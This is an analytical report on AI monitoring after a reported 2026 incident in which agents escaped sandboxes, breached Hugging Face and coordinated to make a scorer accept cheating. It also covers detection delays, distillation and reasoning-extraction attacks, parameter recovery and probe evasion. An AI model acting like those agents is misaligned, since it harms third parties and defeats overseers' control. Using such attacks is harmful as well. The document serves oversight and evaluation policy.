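The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long exposure can last when no one is watching. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the first escape attempts to 9 July and the breach itself to 11–13 July. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs on the weekend of 18–19 July. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents did much of the work inside Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours. The attack had therefore ended several days before anyone at OpenAI knew whose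 agents were responsible.

OpenAI now reports much faster times. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes its expanded monitoring, and the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* gives the main results. When OpenAI replayed the July activity with the new monitoring running, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today adds that the training run was still under way at that point.

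The September figures cover detection and the wait before review began, but not how long the review took or how long the model kept running, so the exposure was at least 18 minutes and perhaps much more. OpenAI's stated target in August was an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Meeting both targets would limit exposure to about an hour, plus any time before the monitoring picked up the activity and the time needed to carry out the pause.

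OpenAI reported all these times itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. The replay is also an easier test than a new attack, since OpenAI built the new monitoring after studying this one. It tests only detection, and the earlier warnings suggest that detection wasn't the only weak point. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company on 27 June, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs before the breach. Metz and Stone report that an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet as early as May. A faster alert wouldn't have helped much if staff had missed it or failed to act on it too.

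Alerts go unread partly because of false alarms. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has so many false alarms that only alerts from frontier training can reach staff at any hour. Alerts from most other monitored work reach staff during working hours, and the company has switched off alerts for internal use of its coding agent, Codex. An alert limited to working hours that is raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is more than twice the 30-hour margin in the replay. The breach of Hugging Face began on a Saturday.

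OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody cleared a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would firmly limit review time, but any false alarm that staff didn't clear in time would halt legitimate work. The safeguard would be practical only if critical alerts were rare and mostly correct.

Acting on an alert can cause far more delay than the monitoring itself. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune, following a two-week pause in August. Most of that time went on repairing and strengthening the environments that contain the models, so it would be unfair to attribute it to reading internal states. Still, a developer deciding how closely to monitor a model has to expect that monitoring will sometimes reveal a problem that stops work. OpenAI also acknowledges in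 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow model releases.

### The monitorability tax

The added delay and computation described so far come from reading a model that the developer has already chosen. A developer can also incur a "monitorability tax" by choosing a model that is easier to read. OpenAI's December 2025 study of chain-of-thought monitoring examined this choice.

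The researchers trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. They gave each model the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, then ran it at several levels of reasoning effort so they could compare how monitorable models were when they performed equally well on standard tests. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and a monitor could learn more from the smaller model's chain of thought.

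As in the argument over looping, the likely reason is that a model doing less computation per token has to write down more of its reasoning. But writing more tokens can take more computation in total, even though each token takes less.

OpenAI calls the loss of capability small but gives no single figure for the tax. The following invented case shows how it could work, again counting two operations per parameter per token and assuming that both models do equally well:

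| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens written | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Total operations | 800 trillion | 1,600 trillion |
| Speed | 50 tokens a second | 100 tokens a second |
| Time to answer | 40 seconds | 160 seconds |

In this example, the tax for choosing the small model is twice the computation and four times the wait. The monitor also has eight times as much text to read, so monitoring takes more computation too. A developer could instead use the extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would usually make it more capable. OpenAI also counts giving up that gain as part of the tax.

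OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model didn't fit the trend, so chance may account for some of the pattern. The comparison left out waiting time, which could matter more than computation to someone using the model. The capability tests were close to what the models had trained on, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. Switching to a smaller model isn't possible for tasks that only the largest model can do at full effort, which may be the tasks that overseers worry about most.

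Asking a model for more reasoning only when there is some doubt takes less computation. OpenAI's method of asking a model follow-up questions about an answer it has already given adds computation only in the cases someone chooses to examine. It can't prevent an action that has already taken effect, but it may shorten the review.

The developer pays the monitorability tax first, because it buys the chips. It can pass the cost on to business customers, who usually pay by the token, while people on a fixed subscription would mostly get longer waits or tighter limits. A developer that paid the tax alone might lose customers to a faster rival, so companies have a reason to prefer common rules such as the limits Pachocki proposed. Too little monitoring can harm people who never chose the model, as it harmed Hugging Face in July.

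## What can adversaries learn from disclosed internal states?

A developer can monitor its model's internal states privately, but if it shares them with customers, evaluators or the public, some recipients could use them to copy the model's abilities, work out its parameters, recover what a user typed or find ways around its safeguards. Copying is the best documented of these risks and has done the most to change what ordinary users can see.

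### Why reasoning text is good training material

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers or reasoning of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when rivals do it without permission, often through networks of fake accounts.

Reasoning text makes the student's task much easier. Suppose the student trains on a mathematics problem x whose answer y is a whole number from 0 to 999. With only the answer, training raises log p(y | x). The answer carries at most log₂(1000) ≈ 10 bits, and nothing in it indicates how to get from x to y. With the teacher's chain of thought c as well, training raises

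log p(c, y | x) = Σ log p(c_t | x, c_<t) + log p(y | x, c)

where c_t is one token of the reasoning and c_<t is all the reasoning before it. A 2,000-token chain of thought turns one hard prediction into 2,000 easier ones. If each token carries one bit that the student couldn't already predict, the text supplies 200 times as much information as the answer. Much of that will be mere phrasing, but some of it covers things the answer leaves out, such as how the teacher split up the problem, which approaches it dropped and when it went back to check.

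Reasoning that a model writes after settling on its answer gives an overseer poor evidence of how it decided. The same reasoning is still useful to an adversary training a copy of the model if imitating it leads to correct answers.

A capable student model may need very little disclosed reasoning to learn from. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. With a technique for controlling how long it reasoned, the student beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. It had 32 billion parameters and was already good at mathematics, so the examples probably taught it a way of working through problems more than new knowledge.

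In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a more direct comparison. The company trained student models, all from the same starting model, on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some students got what a customer sees (final answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning), while others got the exact chains of thought. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after a first stage of imitation. After further training, it was ahead only at the highest level of computation tested, and the student with summaries did better at lower levels.

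OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. That seems fair for a copier who stops after the first stage of training. It is less convincing for a well-funded laboratory, because the later training was reinforcement learning, in which a student model can develop its own reasoning. These results also suggest that summaries already reveal a good deal.

### How users lost sight of the raw text

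OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview in September 2024. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the text. OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to follow its content policies, because it wanted the text to remain good evidence, and it did not want to show users text that lacked this training.

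The monitoring argument is much the same as the one Korbak and colleagues later made against publication. It justifies hiding the raw reasoning from the public, but not from an outside evaluator who understands that it may look bad. Competitive advantage is a reason to hide the reasoning from anyone who might copy it or pass it on.

Hiding o1's chain of thought offered only partial protection. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that o1's answers also proceeded step by step, which might have been enough to help train a rival. Users could read R1's full chain of thought, and many of them liked this. OpenAI had been showing summaries of o3-mini's reasoning that were sometimes wrong, and in February it began to show more of the reasoning (*OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*, 2025).

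Other companies soon began to disclose less. In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 models with summaries. Anthropic had shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning, but it began to summarise longer chains of thought with Claude 4, released the same month.

### Reports of large-scale copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning. For MiniMax, which accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, Anthropic lists only coding and tool use as targets. Evidently, a rival can find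 a model's abilities worth copying even without its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that targeted hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, with the heaviest traffic on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but did not know whether all the operators belonged to one group. It also cautioned that the requests were "not necessarily successful". Just Security reports that Google documented similar attempts against Gemini.

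The developers base these attributions on account and network data that outsiders can't inspect. Moonshot has denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that China rejects the accusations. It also points out that the American companies trained their own models on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books. That may weaken their moral case, but it isn't evidence about whether the copying took place.

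It is harder to establish how much the rivals gained. The number of exchanges measures what they collected, but they might have built similar abilities without it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes Anthropic's claim that another Chinese laboratory, Zhipu, extracted cyber abilities from American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable openly available model for cyber work, but that judgement does not show how much of the model's ability came from copying.

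Copying can cause harm beyond lost sales. A student model can learn a dangerous skill without the training and filters that stop the teacher from misusing it. If the student's developer then publishes its weights, nobody can recall them. Developers therefore have a safety reason to prevent copying through secrecy, though the same secrecy also serves their commercial interests.

### How well does hiding work?

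Until recently, attackers could often recover a model's hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's tests against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, automated attackers recovered the model's reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time on average. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers had also recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in July 2026, but that their attacks stopped working after they told the companies.

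Defences have improved a great deal since then. In OpenAI's test, the success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra fell to 0.2%, and the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI now trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, screens inputs and outputs, and discards the stored reasoning if someone rewrites an earlier message. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that similar measures have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

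These are the companies' own measurements, and a low success rate protects less when attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.2% of the time, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 chains of thought, twice as many as the *s1* student model needed. Limits on accounts therefore matter too. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against its new defences.

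Copiers don't rely only on a model's disclosed reasoning. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told the US Congress in February 2026 that Chinese companies had "moved beyond chain-of-thought (CoT) extraction" towards multi-stage methods that combine generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and training on preferences between answers. The July campaign suggests that they still used extraction as well. Some copiers buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, a practice developers can hardly detect from the traffic.

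A different defence is to alter the reasoning before showing it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to rewrite a teacher model's reasoning so that it is less useful for training. Customers could still have a readable version, but an overseer would no longer be reading what the model wrote. The developer would need to keep the original and give it to anyone who has to investigate.

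The strongest argument for hiding a model's raw reasoning is that it makes copying the model slower and more expensive, particularly for rivals who can't afford much further training. Rivals can still copy the model by training on its answers.

### What hiding costs

OpenAI billed customers for the reasoning tokens its first o1 models produced but kept those tokens invisible, and it suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for suitable requests. At three-quarters of a word per token, a customer who used the full allowance and got a 500-word answer would pay for about 19,000 words and could read less than 3% of them. Willison, who builds software on language models, objected to the billing and called the decision to hide the tokens "a big step backwards" because it hid key details of how a model had handled his prompts.

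Hiding the chain of thought from customers matters more with agents. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that a chain of thought is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so a customer who can't see it may discover the problem only after the agent has done damage. The developer may also be watching, but it doesn't know what the customer wanted, so only the customer may realise that an agent is about to delete the wrong files. A prompt, accurate summary could be enough for the customer to catch that mistake.

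Customers have no good way to check whether a summary of a model's reasoning is accurate, because the developer withholds the full text they would need to compare it with. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* observed in 2025 that no tools existed for assessing how well summaries matched the full text.

Hidden reasoning also complicates ordinary software. A model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so developers have built special interfaces that carry the text forward without exposing it. Goedecke criticises OpenAI for presenting one such interface as simpler and more flexible when, in his view, it is mainly a workaround for secrecy. Anthropic's new defences also required changes to some customers' software, and since September the company has charged for certain requests that its filters block. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*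 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a service with ten million requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them, and some of the affected customers would still be charged.

Outside researchers can't easily test whether the strongest models' reasoning predicts misconduct, or check developers' claims that this reasoning is becoming less informative. They can study open models' chains of thought, but the results may not carry over to larger models, as the conflicting findings on chain-of-thought controllability suggest.

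Much of this risk is avoidable because checking a model usually takes far less text than copying it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher model's outputs the copier can obtain. An evaluator who read 1,000 chains of thought would see less than 1% of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three it reported. The *s1* result means that a small sample isn't automatically harmless, so it also matters who receives it. But the risk that anonymous accounts will make millions of requests is a weak reason to refuse a few hundred transcripts to a known evaluator or to a hospital investigating its own agent.

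*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) recommends graduated access along these lines, with full reasoning for businesses in critical fields, data for safety researchers, and auditable records for regulators. This is difficult mainly because a business customer can be a front for a rival, as the fraudulent accounts show. Developers would have to verify customers more carefully, which would take time and exclude some honest ones.

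### Working out the parameters

Distillation produces a new model with similar abilities, while recovering the original's weights gives an adversary the model itself. Gradients can help with this recovery because they contain more information about the weights than outputs do.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

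The gradient of a linear model's output with respect to its input is (w₁, w₂, …, w_d), so one gradient reveals every weight. An output is a single number and gives only one equation in d unknowns. Someone who can see only outputs therefore needs about d queries, or about a million for a model with a million weights.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network with h hidden units:

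f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

"Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations" showed that a two-layer ReLU network with h hidden units can be recovered from on the order of h log h gradient queries, regardless of the number of inputs. Each hidden unit has one weight per input and one output weight, so a network with 100 hidden units and 10,000 inputs has about a million weights. Ignoring constant factors, 100 × ln(100) ≈ 460 gradients would be enough to recover it. The finding was awkward for people who wanted more transparent models, because a common way to explain a decision was to show users a gradient as a map of which inputs had mattered.

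The proof doesn't extend to large language models, which have many more layers and a more complicated structure. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gradient with respect to the token embeddings of a 1,000-token prompt contains about 8.2 million numbers. Recovering the model's 70 billion weights at the same precision would therefore take at least about 8,500 such gradients, even if none of the numbers were redundant. Solving for the weights from those gradients would also be very hard. Still, an interface that returns unlimited gradients reveals far more than one that returns text.

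In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that even an interface without gradients could leak parameters if it returned detailed information about token probabilities. A model's last step multiplies an activation by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. There are far more tokens than values in the activation, so the scores follow a pattern that depends on the matrix. The researchers used this pattern to recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates, from two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20. They also determined the length of the activations in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

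The researchers told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack recovered too little to run a model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding matrix would hold about 128,000 × 8,192 ≈ 1 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model. The episode mainly shows that developers can expose parameters through a feature they thought harmless.

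Withholding gradients from everyone would also have drawbacks. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) write that outside evaluators can use gradients to find hidden triggers that make a model misbehave and to measure how far sensitive attributes such as gender influence its decisions. Structured access would often let evaluators run these tests without keeping the gradients.

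### Recovering what a user typed

Activations can also expose the person who wrote the prompt, because they may retain all the information in it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts have zero probability of producing exactly the same activation at the last token in a standard transformer language model, if training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps. They then ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with matching activations. They also built a method that reconstructed the exact prompt from the activations at one layer.

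The method requires access to the model, to compute activations for comparison, and the activations for every token at the chosen layer. A stranger with a leaked file of activations from a closed model couldn't apply it directly, but the developer's staff could, and so could anyone if the model were open. The proof also assumes exact numbers, while real systems round them. One activation in Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 131,000 bits, enough for only about 7,700 tokens at 17 bits each, so longer prompts can't all have different activations. Adding noise or keeping only part of an activation can make exact recovery even harder, but someone might still recover the gist of the prompt.

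A company that deletes its users' prompts but keeps the activations shouldn't call the remaining data anonymous. It should protect stored activations as carefully as the text they came from.

An adversary can learn a user's private information from readable internal states without using any mathematics. A chain of thought often repeats the request, including any names or medical details in it, and NLA text sometimes contains whole sentences from the original. Tom's Hardware reports that one of OpenAI's fixes after the July campaign closed a flaw that could let someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. OpenAI said nobody had gained direct access to stored conversations.

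In routine evaluations, evaluators can easily keep private text out of the activations by writing their own prompts. But to investigate real harm, such as harm from a chatbot's advice to a particular patient, they need the real conversation, and the people in it have a stake in who reads it.

### Revealing the safeguards

People can evade a detector more easily when they know what it looks for, so a developer that publishes a probe's weights, its threshold or its score for every request risks weakening the probe.

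Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding out whether the detector works. A developer may test its probe on easy cases, or set the threshold so high that the probe rarely raises an alert, and users would not notice. Tlaie and Farrell argue that internal assessments are subject to commercial priorities and that outside evaluators can find what a company's own staff miss. They also complain that black-box testing mostly amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe". They cite precedents for deeper access in European rules, which require audits of very large online platforms and outside assessment of high-risk medical devices.

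The two concerns conflict less than they seem to, because the details that help people evade a detector aren't the ones the public needs to judge it. Cryptographers have long preferred systems that remain secure when everything except the key is public. By analogy, a developer could publish a probe's general design, the kinds of misuse it covers and its error rates, while keeping the weights and threshold secret. A safeguard that fails as soon as its design is known was probably fragile anyway. Google and Anthropic have already published designs and test results for some of their probes. The analogy with cryptography is imperfect, because people can learn something about a detector by noticing what it blocks, whereas a good cryptographic key is practically impossible to guess.

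To verify the developer's published error rates, someone independent has to run the detector on cases the developer didn't choose. That person needs more detail than the public does. Companies may resist by calling the information a trade secret, as they can in lawsuits. Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who sees the information and under what conditions, but not to withhold it from everyone outside the company.

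### Who could do what with each kind of access?

The risk of disclosure depends on the recipient as well as the material. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. "Public" means the developer publishes examples or, in the last row, the whole model. "Customer" means anyone with an account can get the material for large numbers of their own requests. Evaluators and regulators are assumed to be identified, to receive limited quantities of material and to be bound by confidentiality.

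| Artefact | Public | Customer | Evaluator | Regulator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Copied abilities |
| Raw CoT | Moderate | High | Low | Low | Copied abilities; exposed user text |
| Probe scores | Moderate | High | Low | Low | Evasion of the safeguard |
| Activations | High if from real users | Moderate | Low with test prompts | Moderate if from real users | Exposed user text |
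| Gradients | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Recovered parameters |
| Weights | High | High | High if a copy leaves the developer | High if a copy leaves the developer | Theft of the whole model and removal of its safeguards |

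## How can outside evaluators get access without leaks?

Even a known evaluator who reads only a limited amount of material could leak some of it, and developers cite that risk when they restrict what evaluators see. The depth of access an evaluator needs depends on what they are trying to find out.

### What each level of access permits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. They matched common audit techniques to the access each one requires, roughly as follows:

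| Analysis | Least access that permits it |
|---|---|
| Test questions and trial-and-error attacks | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by the probabilities of possible next tokens | Grey-box |
| Attacks guided by gradients, changes to activations, tracing of the model's computation, further training | De facto white-box |
| Checks on training data, source code and the developer's methods | Outside-the-box |
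| Copying the weights | Full white-box |

"Outside-the-box" access means access to information about how the developer built and uses the model, not to the model itself. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights, which none of the audit techniques requires, so a developer's wish to keep the weights on its own machines is a poor reason to refuse deep access.

Black-box tests miss failures partly because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Gradients let the auditor search for failures instead of relying on random prompts.

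Black-box access also hides which part of a product produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked the request. A filter gives no protection once someone has stolen the weights. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to flatter users' politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers this way. The logic is sound, but a capable model will probably represent a user's politics when they are obvious from the conversation, so few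 capable models would pass this test. A model can also represent a user's politics without acting on them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Such access exposes less of the model, works the same way on any model and tests the behaviour that users will meet. That last advantage has weakened, because models can recognise tests and behave better in them. But deeper access doesn't guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench*, the best tools for finding planted faults were black-box.

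The case for giving evaluators more access is probably strongest for outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data. An outside evaluator who had every activation but no training data could only have guessed at the cause of Claude's Russian replies.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Structured access keeps the weights behind an interface. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which evaluators have complete access to a mock model and mock data. They develop their tests on these, and the developer then runs the tests on the real model.

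The interface can still leak weights through the numbers it returns. Suppose it reports the product of a weight and an activation, and the evaluator can also get the activation. If the product is 0.06 and the activation is 0.3, the evaluator can divide to find that the weight is 0.2. Someone therefore has to check what each analysis reveals, and Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

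Capping the size of the results is a cruder safeguard, but it also limits leaks that nobody foresaw. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so an evaluator who may take away 100 megabytes of results could copy less than a thousandth of them.

The main drawback of structured access is the engineering it requires. Casper and colleagues described designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. Developers have tried parts of the idea on leading models. OpenAI, for example, let customers train GPT-3.5 further without giving them its weights, though this is much more limited than letting an evaluator run any analysis.

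Limiting how many results evaluators can take out does not protect ideas, because an idea can be short enough to state in one sentence. For example, the fact that a model reuses its layers may be a valuable secret.

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can learn many such secrets. They can also repeat an experiment the same day and ask staff what an odd result means. The weights and records stay in the building, but evaluators still remember what they learned after they leave. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities on site. They add that a developer's own employees may be more likely to spread its know-how, because rivals regularly recruit them. This holds only if rivals don't recruit evaluators too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded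 assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols.

On-site work requires office space, equipment and staff time to answer questions. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called it the preferred format but said it was infeasible at the time. By October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had hosted evaluators, so on-site work is at least feasible for a company that wants it.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them, and can certify which program it ran. In principle, the developer could put in the weights, the evaluator could put in the test questions, and both would get only the agreed results. This would stop the developer from training the model on the questions.

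The results could still reveal something. Alongside enclaves, Tlaie and Farrell list differential privacy, which adds noise so that a result reveals little about any one record. Enclaves need suitable hardware, and they make errors harder to investigate because nobody can look inside during a test. The published terms of the 2026 evaluations describe company offices and equipment, not enclaves, so enclaves appear to be untried on a frontier model.

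Contracts can restrict what evaluators reveal from memory. Financial auditors sign non-disclosure clauses and detailed terms of engagement, and American law also restricts their conflicts of interest. A contract can't prevent a leak, but it can make leaking expensive for the person responsible. Evaluators of frontier models already work under such contracts. These contracts involve legal fees, and a developer can also use them to control what an evaluator publishes.

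Contracts can't prevent hackers from stealing what an evaluator holds. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026 at the nonprofit, which evaluates AI models. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed the organisation's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, which is a good reason to leave the material on the developers' machines.

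### Grading access

The word "access" can cover anything from a customer account to a desk beside the engineers. Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of it: access to the model, information about the model and time. They propose three levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

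Under the European Union's code of practice, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the code's different standards, though they expect those standards to change.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support rather than what access the auditor received. They also want assurance to continue after the first inspection. An auditor given AL3 access for only two days would still have little basis for a conclusion.

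Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three-tier scheme for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third adds access like an employee's. A drawback of linking publication to access is that an evaluator in the lowest tier who finds a serious fault would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone.

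### Six days at OpenAI

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine records of its agents' actions and reasoning. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the start of their report, in which they say they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI initially allowed them two days, then invited them back twice.

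*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours for reading, or about seven minutes per agent.

The investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, and described the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Much of the work ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. OpenAI covered the cost of the computation, which METR valued at about $400,000.

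The investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read the reasons the agents had written down, but could not rerun the model under different circumstances to test whether those reasons mattered.

METR had set a higher standard in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigations of serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. A week of transcripts provides little evidence of how training produced a motive. To study that, investigators would need training records and earlier versions of the model.

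Even with this limited access, the investigators concluded that agents had coordinated for days to get an automated scorer to accept cheating. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report. Time, scope and the missing model seem to have limited the investigation more than redactions did.

Other evaluators have had more time to study a narrower question. METR's *Updates* describe a METR employee and a Redwood employee spending three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and a METR employee spending three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

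Less is public about the UK AI Security Institute's access. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave the UK institute early access to o3 to test cyber, chemical and other capabilities. It also says outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates. The word "early" refers only to timing, so how much of the model's internals they could examine is unclear. The UK institute later had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also ran a simulation in which a monitor read GPT-6 Astra's full chain of thought, which suggests that it can now get raw reasoning for at least some tests.

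### What came of the September pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The two companies have carried out these pledges quite differently.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. In earlier negotiations, according to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

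Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, was a less independent choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

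OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, including source code, training data and discussions with researchers. The arrangements at the two companies compare as follows:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
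| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams can | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training data, rewards, available reasoning and intermediate versions of models | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts, intermediate versions and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
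| Transluce at OpenAI | Raw chains of thought, a few models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Other terms vary too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part.

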